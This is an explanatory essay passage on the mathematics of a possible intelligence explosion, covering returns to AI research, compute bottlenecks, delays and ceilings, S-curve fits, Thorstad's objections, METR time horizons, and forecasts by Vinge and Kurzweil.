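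The blow-up formula gives the same result with less calculation. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up, so it reaches ten times its starting value when a tenth of the time is left. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 19 months, and 90% of that is 17 months. By then, software is about 370 times as good as at the start. The equation fits infinitely many more doublings into the remaining eight weeks, but the authors say it breaks down in the limit.

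The timing also depends on what "doubling time" means. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that the blow-up comes after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but after 16.65 months if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate. The second figure is lower because growth speeds up during the first doubling.

Changing r makes a much bigger difference. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

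| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten times as fast after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | never | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months | 10 months |

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher gets more done when there are more of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) rules this out by restricting λ to 1 or less. When growth is steady, historical data can only be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, so one can lower both in proportion and keep r at 1.39. The tenfold speed-up then takes 23 months with λ at 1 and 44 months with λ at 0.5. r determines whether growth explodes, and for a given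 r, a lower λ delays the explosion.

Chan and colleagues give many reasons to doubt their estimates of r, including that it is unclear what A should measure. The number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently the software runs, but the estimates use the efficiency of training. Better training mostly produces more capable systems rather than more copies, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effective research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". This assumption could be too cautious, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may never equal one genius.

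Data could run short too. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Training models on problems whose answers a computer can check can partly replace it, and this works well in mathematics and programming. AI research has many such problems, but training a model in biology may require waiting for laboratory results. Long training runs could also slow progress.

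### The jump at the start

If a company went from thousands of researchers to millions, its progress would probably speed up on the first day. Jones's equation predicts an absurdly large jump. With λ at 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues leave the jump out and start at today's pace, so in their example the first year after full automation brings less than two years' worth of software progress, and most of the speedup comes later.

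Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the jump again but estimate its size separately. Their scenario starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From surveys of AI researchers and a list of things such systems could do, they guess that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They hold computing power constant, which is conservative because companies would presumably keep buying chips.

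They then put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They place the limit on how good software can get between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point. The effective computing power behind AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. In the model, r shrinks as software approaches the limit.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. They got about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 40% chance that it would fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances were about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. Three years of progress led from GPT-2, whose output was mostly rambling, to the first ChatGPT, and another three led to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The explosion would start from systems that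 already match human researchers.

These are years of total progress. In the model, half of recent progress comes from software and half from more computing power, so three years of total progress from software alone means six years of software progress. The median jump of 8 is enough for this even if nothing accelerates afterwards. At r = 1, the company would make eight years of software progress every year, or four years of total progress. A fast year therefore doesn't require an explosion in the mathematical sense, and a forecaster who thinks r is slightly below 1 can still expect a fast year.

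The jump is hard to check because nobody has ever had the workforce it describes. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and list "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations. They trust the rough picture more than the figures. In that picture, AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast and might be ten times as fast, but thirty times as fast would require a new paradigm.

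### Research in one field speeding up another

AI systems could improve other things besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software.

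The network matters because sectors can explode together even if none would alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises its own rate of progress by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%. If chips stand still, software's level A follows dA/dt = A^0.8, and its percentage growth rate falls. If both advance together from the same level, each follows dA/dt = A^0.8 × A^0.3 = A^1.1, which is hyperbolic growth.

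For a larger network, these percentages form a table with a row and a column for each sector. Growth explodes if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is above 1. In the example it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic feedback loop to this technological one. Better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. If AI systems do the research, companies can expand it by buying more chips. This restores the link between output and the number of minds, which the demographic transition broke. Cunningham and colleagues point out that such a loop can in principle accelerate growth without better algorithms, just by funding more computing power and data.

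Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years once AI systems take over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This suggests that a singularity doesn't require anywhere near full automation of the rest of the economy. But the simulation starts from fully automated software research, so dating the singularity also requires knowing when software research will be fully automated.

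AI may never fully automate AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates how much work AI systems do per chip from the share of research tasks they can do at all. In its model, that share never reaches 100%, so research always needs some human work.

Suppose researchers have to do a project's tasks one after another, and people must do a tenth of the work. Infinitely fast AI systems would then make the project only ten times as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, they would have to take over nine tenths of the work people were still doing. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation keeps advancing quickly enough. The arithmetic supports this, but as Chan and colleagues say, there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

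### Measuring r

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Nobody knows either growth rate well.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how long software improvements take to double AI's efficiency. The doubling time was 16 months for training image-recognition systems, 4 to 6 months for translation systems, and about 8 months for language models, with a range from 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The paper's overall estimate for language models is about 6 months. In the 17-month calculation, a first doubling of 6 months instead of 4.5 would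 delay the tenfold speed-up to 23 months, even with r unchanged. Slower software growth would also lower the estimate of r, which would delay the speed-up further.

Research effort is harder to count. Ho and Whitfill estimated it in each field from publication records. Their 90% ranges for r were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as residual connections, a computer vision technique that language models rely on. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, these estimates overstate the growth in total effort, and the true r is higher.

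Computing power probably distorts r more, and in the other direction. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and their supply of chips grew enormously over the years the data cover. Some of what looks like software progress depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power but fairly small gains at low computing power. In an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than in the past.

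Figures gathered by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If a third of research spending went on people and the rest on experiments, and the computing power for experiments grew as fast as the stock of chips, research effort grew about threefold a year. One estimate of software progress is also threefold a year, which makes r almost exactly 1. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for everything developers do to improve a model. The lowest gives an r of about 0.4, and the highest about 2.1.

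To judge whether software progress could explode without more chips, r has to be scaled down, because automation multiplies only the labour. In the simplest model with two inputs, a 1% increase in labour alone raises research effort by a third of 1%, because labour is a third of spending here. With the chips fixed, only a third of r drives the feedback. Ho and Whitfill made this correction to their own estimates, and all the central values fell below 1. The same correction lowers the 2.1 to 0.7.

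Davidson and Houlden use the same two-input model and still get a median of 1.2, partly because they assume AI researchers will become smarter as well as more numerous. For smarter researchers to make up for the fixed number of chips and bring Ho and Whitfill's corrected values back up to 1, each doubling of software quality would have to have the same effect as a three- to sixfold increase in the number of researchers.

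Ryan Greenblatt, whom Davidson and Houlden quote, guesses that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might bring a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, but the extra copies and speed account for only 12 doublings of labour. Greater ability would have to supply the rest, so each new system would have to be worth at least 800,000 of the old ones at the same speed. That sounds like a lot, but it might be possible if no number of mediocre researchers can equal a genius.

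Even a perfectly measured historical r might mislead. Epoch AI has published an objection by Phil Trammell, who argues that research can only be done in parallel up to a point. In the past, research effort and software quality grew together over years. A million researchers who arrive at once can't build on results that don't exist yet. In Trammell's alternative equation, the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can contribute.

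### Whether researchers can replace chips

Dividing r by three assumes that labour and computing power are moderately good substitutes for each other. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how substitutable they really are, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. The condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on σ.

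| Relation between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | r above 3, if labour's share is a third |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0 |

A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Software progress would then explode even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, a lack of experiments almost certainly stalls the loop.

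One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies increased their computing power per employee so much that they spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if computing power and labor are substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them, σ, was 2.58.

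The economists then re-estimated σ, counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, because a useful experiment may have to grow as those models grow. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as people do with things they can't replace. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

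The same 27 observations therefore leave an explosion possible or all but rule it out, depending on how large an experiment has to be. The data are also weak. For every company and year, Whitfill and Wu assume that research used a third as much computing power as training, the reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio does not distort the result if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

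Optimists reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and Forethought expects this to ease the bottleneck. But the same algorithms also make the largest models effectively larger, so a company can run no more experiments near that size than before. A better reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Running experiments at a fixed fraction of full size doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating from small models could change it. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly find better methods of extrapolation, and say settling the question will take more data.

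The data also come from companies that could hire more people but not people who think thirty times as fast, so they may provide little evidence about whether such researchers could get by with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu list as a limitation that they treat all labour as equal in quality.

Finally, a bottleneck can take effect late. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a case where σ is about 0.83 and labour and computing power start with equal weight. If computing power is fixed, ten times the labour produces 2.8 times the research output, and a thousand times the labour produces about ten times the output. No amount of labour can produce more than 32 times the output, though that would still be an enormous speed-up. If σ is 0.5, output can only double, so the limit depends heavily on how far σ is below 1.

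### A test before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how much a gain in AI capabilities raises the productivity of AI research, which can be done before that research is fully automated. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calibration, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9% per point. The feedback was therefore still too weak in September 2026, though the figure has been rising.

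Crossing the threshold might bring only what the economists call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. However much they improve it, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. The acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can easily check, such as making code run faster, and leave most of the economy unchanged.

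AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems that do research, although this amount largely determines the size of the automated workforce.

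## Delays and ceilings that change the shape of the growth

The equation for self-improving software, dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), makes two simplifying assumptions that affect its blow-up date. It assumes that the growth rate rises as a power of the current level, and that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Real companies have to train, test and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. When Ord relaxes these two assumptions, singularities become much harder to get.

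### Between exponential and hyperbolic growth

A power law leaves no middle ground, because exponential growth turns hyperbolic as soon as the growth exponent rises above zero. Doubly exponential growth, which gets ever steeper but has no blow-up date, lies in between. Ord's equation for it is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, but slowly. When A goes from a thousand to a million, log A only doubles. With a growth exponent of 0.39, Chan and colleagues' central estimate, the same increase in A would make the growth rate 15 times as high.

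Ord suggests that such an equation might arise if each AI researcher gets slightly more done the more colleagues there are. With A researchers, total progress could then be proportional to A times log A. Kurzweil preferred the same equation because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

Multiplying the right-hand side by log(log A) gives triply exponential growth, still without a singularity. Adding more factors of this kind never produces one, but squaring the last factor in any of these equations does. The gap between exponential and singular growth is therefore narrow. Ord would have treated it as a curiosity, except that delays make it much wider.

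### Why the rounds have to get shorter

The *generation time* is how long one round of improvement takes before its result can help with the next. If it stays constant, there can be no singularity, however much each round achieves. As in the stepwise models of population and milestones, reaching infinity in a finite time takes infinitely many rounds, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

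Ord proves that capability has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity.

If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, but so slowly that the first 12,367 rounds take ten years. If the second round instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, and so on, all the rounds together take less than 20 months. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same dividing line for computers that design their successors. A singularity occurs if their speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

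The two conditions are independent, so no amount of improvement makes up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and only adds 1/n to A. Only the second case produces a singularity, even though its improvements are much smaller.

A system with a singularity can grow far more slowly for decades than one without. If both start at 1, the system without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits after just over two years. The system with one reaches only about 70 after 50 years and takes about 101 years to reach infinity.

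Doubling times, which forecasters usually track, can't show whether rounds of improvement are getting shorter. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, described the loop that Chalmers later used, in which AI systems design ever faster computers for themselves. Successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, for a total of four years. Each doubling is one round and the speed has no limit, so Ord's theorem implies a singularity.

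Now suppose each round has a minimum length, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The table counts only completed doublings.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 65,536 times |
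| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | about 537 million times |
| No minimum | infinite | no value | no value |

Any floor on the doubling time prevents a singularity. Once the doubling time reaches that floor, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate than before. With a floor of six months, speed after ten years is about 2,000 times what it would have been at the old pace.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, it soon runs out of useful changes.

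The gap between model releases is a rough guide to how long one round of the main loop takes. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A full round may take longer than the gap between releases, because a company can work on several models at once, or less time, because its researchers can use a model before its release.

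### A fixed delay in AI research

Li and colleagues put a delay straight into the research equation. In their version, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software, while the size of the automated workforce depends on the software of some time ago, because improvements take time to deploy. If the delay is D, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity, for every value of the returns ratio r. To see why, write B for A^β. The equation then simplifies to

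dB/dt = C × B(t−D)^r

where C is a constant. With a delay of three months, the speed of progress over the next three months depends only on the past three, which are already over and finite. Growth over the next three months is therefore finite too, and the argument repeats forever.

If r is above 1, growth is still extremely fast even with a delay. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r over each delay period. With r at 1.386 and a three-month delay, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was a thousand times as good as at the start would be a million times as good 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as good 6.4 months after that. With a one-month delay, log A would double about every two months.

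The proof doesn't cover systems that also have a feedback channel with no delay. That exception may matter little in practice, since even rewriting a scaffold takes seconds.

Growth could still be dangerous or hard to manage without a singularity. If AI sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what people would have achieved in a decade without AI, and Ord expects that speedup alone to create many of the dangers of an explosion.

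### How a ceiling turns the curve into an S

A delay limits how quickly capability can grow, while a ceiling limits how far. In logistic growth, the ceiling K enters through a bracket:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

The bracket shrinks from almost 1 to zero as A approaches K, and the curve is steepest at half the ceiling.

The same bracket can put a ceiling on hyperbolic growth. For example, one hyperbola starts at 1, grows by 2% a year at first and would reach infinity after 50 years. With a ceiling of 1,000, it passes 100 after 49.7 years and 900 after 50.4 years, then levels off. Most of the rise still happens within about eight months, close to the 50-year mark. This is why Ord thinks a hyperbola can be a good model even though it must eventually fail. It might be accurate for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

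Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Ord lists several things that could set it, besides limits on energy and materials. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same chips. Training data may lack information about some skills, and progress may stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI system that started it. He points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well short of the near-perfect reasoning people often imagine.

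The early part of a growth curve is little help in predicting its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, a logistic curve that started out growing by 2% a year is still growing by 1.98% a year, and no historical record is precise enough to show the difference. The shape of the slowdown matters too. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares S-curves that start alike but slow down in different ways, including one that grows exponentially until it suddenly stops, with no warning in the earlier data.

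### S-curves fitted to AI and to history

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to find the ceiling from data. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, treat the history of AI as a stack of S-curves, each from a new wave of technology:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

L is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems, and a₀ is its starting value. Each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ. The researchers fitted this to counts from 1950 to 2023 and found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third is by far the largest, with a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, compared with 63 for the second. As a check, they fitted a single S-curve to the number of AI preprints from 2008 to 2023, and its midpoint also fell in 2024. They concluded that the current wave will fade around 2035–2040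 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, so a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.9996. But the data stop in 2023 and the third midpoint is in 2024, so the overall count doesn't yet include the slowdown. Its ceiling is extrapolated from the first half of the curve, where the data constrain it least.

Jin and colleagues also tried the type of wavy power law that Johansen and Sornette had used to date a singularity in population. On the overall count, it did almost exactly as well as the three S-curves, scoring 168.9 against their 168.6 on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The S-curves did much better on academic systems alone, but the headline forecast rests on the overall count, where the data give little basis for choosing between a plateau and a singularity.

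The forecast is also about the number of systems and papers, which could level off while the systems kept improving. A fourth wave would change the forecast. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave ends, though their model can't predict when they will come.

Measures of ability allow a more direct test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's data, one for the underlying models and one for their ability to reason step by step. The curve for the underlying models is steepest just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In February 2026, the paper projected that the reasoning curve would soon pass its steepest point and that capabilities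 would then plateau.

AI abilities have not reached a plateau so far. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported rapid improvement in the abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's updated plot of time horizons, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still growing exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A plateau may still come, but the evidence so far goes against the forecast that it was close.

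Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil and Korotayev both used, has argued for S-curves for more than twenty years. In an earlier chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he says that every exponential in nature turns out to be the start of an S-curve. An S-curve starts to fall visibly behind an exponential at around a tenth of its ceiling. Modis treats this point as Kurzweil's "knee", so he expects only about ten times as much growth after it as before. The estimate is useful only if one knows when the knee comes.

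In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that an exponential trend implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic trend put the next milestone around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster that included AI.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, starts again with 14 milestones, from fire to AI, and now dates AI to 2023, ten years earlier than that forecast. He assumes that all milestones are equally important, so a milestone adds more complexity when the next one follows sooner. The result fits a bell-shaped curve, with AI near the top, a smaller cluster around 2050 and decline after that.

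However, Modis's last four waits between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The repeated 46 could be a sign of slowing, but the most recent wait is the shortest on the list. AI's value can't be known until the next milestone arrives, so Modis fits the curve to the first thirteen milestones and extrapolates. By putting AI at the peak, he in effect forecasts that nothing comparable will happen for about 27 years. He calls the method approximate, and also links the peak to population, whose growth he says leads complexity by about 25 years. That link would weaken if AI systems took over much of the inventing, since companies can copy them regardless of the birth rate.

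### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives four reasons why the growth would slow before that point: ideas get harder to find, single bottlenecks hold up the whole process, physical limits close off routes to improvement, and intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

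Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, researchers kept Moore's law going even though their productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that better researchers wouldn't change this pattern, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

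That is a good argument against assuming easy progress, but the equation for self-improving software already includes it, along with the growth of the automated workforce. A commenter on a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, posted on a forum for effective altruists, replied that research output can grow faster than the difficulty, even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last.

Thorstad's own example of chips shows how. If productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace stayed the same, research effort must have risen eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years, chip performance doubled every two years, or more than 21 times. The returns ratio, the number of performance doublings per doubling of effort, was therefore about 5, far above the 1 needed for an explosion. Chip performance still didn't explode, because chips couldn't do the research or build the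 factories. Estimates of the ratio for AI software are much lower, some above 1 and some below, so diminishing returns could still prevent an explosion there.

Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that the growth has to last. Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability make large differences in the result, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns stay high. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole course, so measurements over a limited stretch can't establish one or rule it out, and that includes evidence that returns have been falling.

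Commenters asked Thorstad how long the growth would have to last to count as a singularity. He compared a short acceleration to population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like crossing the edge of a black hole. One commenter objected that the break in history comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents, whatever happens later. Both can be right, because they set different thresholds for a singularity. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, research runs ten times as fast once software is about 370 times as good. Growth could stop there, far too early for Thorstad's singularity, and still leave the world very little time to react.

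The commenter who made the point about research output also argued that the claim is not extraordinary, since Roodman found that world output grew hyperbolically for thousands of years. This reply is weak because growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating more than a century ago.

The evidence on bottlenecks has changed since Thorstad wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI was speeding up the company's own research by roughly a factor of two. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have prevented such a gain. He still thinks that shortage could take effect later. He is right to be cautious, because doubling the speed of a process only shows that the parts AI can't speed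 up took at most half the original time. The maximum speed-up could be a factor of two and a half or a factor of a thousand. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson adds that some recent progress came from ideas getting easier to find, as when developers began training models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers. The supply of new ideas can apparently recover at times, though one such episode doesn't refute the long-run trend of ideas getting harder to find.

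### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, he says, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He argues that computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially, and faster still for intelligence to grow hyperbolically.

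The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer either description.

Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that did grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, is now the obvious candidate, but like the mean time between failures, it can become infinite when a system merely stops making mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. If that chance is 4%, the system completes half of all 17-hour tasks, so its horizon is 17 hours. The horizon is 23 hours at 3%, 34 at 2%, 69 at 1%, and infinite at zero. A steady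 fall in the error rate therefore makes the horizon follow a near-perfect hyperbola, with a singularity that comes only from the choice of measure.

Physicists have encountered singularities like this. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for what we now call a black hole had one singularity at the hole's outer edge and another at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge came from the choice of coordinates. The one at the centre remains in any coordinates.

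By Ord's rule for AI, a singularity on one scale is also a singularity on another if neither scale has an upper limit. Taking the logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, but if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. A percentage score can't go to infinity because it stops at 100. The choice between Elo and odds therefore doesn't affect whether capability appears to be heading for a singularity, but the choice between a time horizon and a success rate can.

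A system with an infinite time horizon might still be unable to learn on the job or have an original idea. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily shorten the next round of improvement, because the horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

The tasks are also easier to judge than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them much "cleaner" than ordinary jobs and notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models on them.

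METR's November update gives an idea of the gap, because it included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reported that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of tests can't show whether this weakness in judgement is a lag or a ceiling. If it is a ceiling, AI systems could become almost perfect at writing code while people still had to decide which research was worth doing.

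### The phases of an explosion

An explosion can still happen with delays and ceilings, and Ord describes a sequence he finds plausible that includes both. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI systems take over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Then the rounds stop getting shorter, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling, which makes the overall curve S-shaped.

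To illustrate the middle of this sequence, suppose the first round takes two and a half months and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into 25 months. If no round could take less than a month, the first nine rounds would be the same, taking about 15 months, but every round after that would take one month.

METR's finding at Anthropic would fit the beginning of the super-exponential phase, but it can't show how long that phase will last. A rising growth rate doesn't by itself imply a singularity. If some measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never reach infinity. Ord therefore proposes that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.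 Unlike a capability score, those figures would show whether each generation was still taking less time than the last.

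## Calendar forecasts and how exact they can be

A calendar date for an intelligence explosion depends on when AI research becomes fully automated and how long the acceleration then takes to reach some chosen level. The feedback equation helps estimate only the second. Chan and colleagues' 17 months to a tenfold speed-up are counted from the day of full automation, so AI research would be running ten times as fast by June 2029 if full automation came in January 2028, or by June 2036 if it came in January 2035.

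Published forecasts give dates for many different milestones, but people often quote them all as dates for "the singularity". You therefore can't tell whether two forecasters agree just by comparing the years they name, even if the years are identical or a decade apart.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's two dates

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is an estimate of the first kind, because it covers only the creation of the first superhuman mind. The window has about four years left, so he may still be right. By giving a 25-year range, he also claimed less precision than most later forecasters.

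Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that nobody could tell it from a person, and he bet on it. He put the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the hardware calculation behind the 2045 date.

Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add about 10²⁶ computations per second, equal to all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 alone to buy that much, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil thought the change in the early 2030s was too small to count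 as a singularity, so he placed the singularity in the mid-2040s.

AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason for choosing a billion. If matching humanity's brainpower every year isn't disruptive enough, it is unclear why a thousand times as much wouldn't be, and on his own figures that would happen around 2036.

The date also depends on very fast progress in hardware. The computing power that $1,000 buys would have to rise a billionfold between about 2032 and 2045, which means doubling 30 times in 13 years, or about once every five months. Kurzweil expected doubling times to keep shrinking. If computing power doubled once a year instead, the rise would take 30 years and the singularity would move to the early 2060s.

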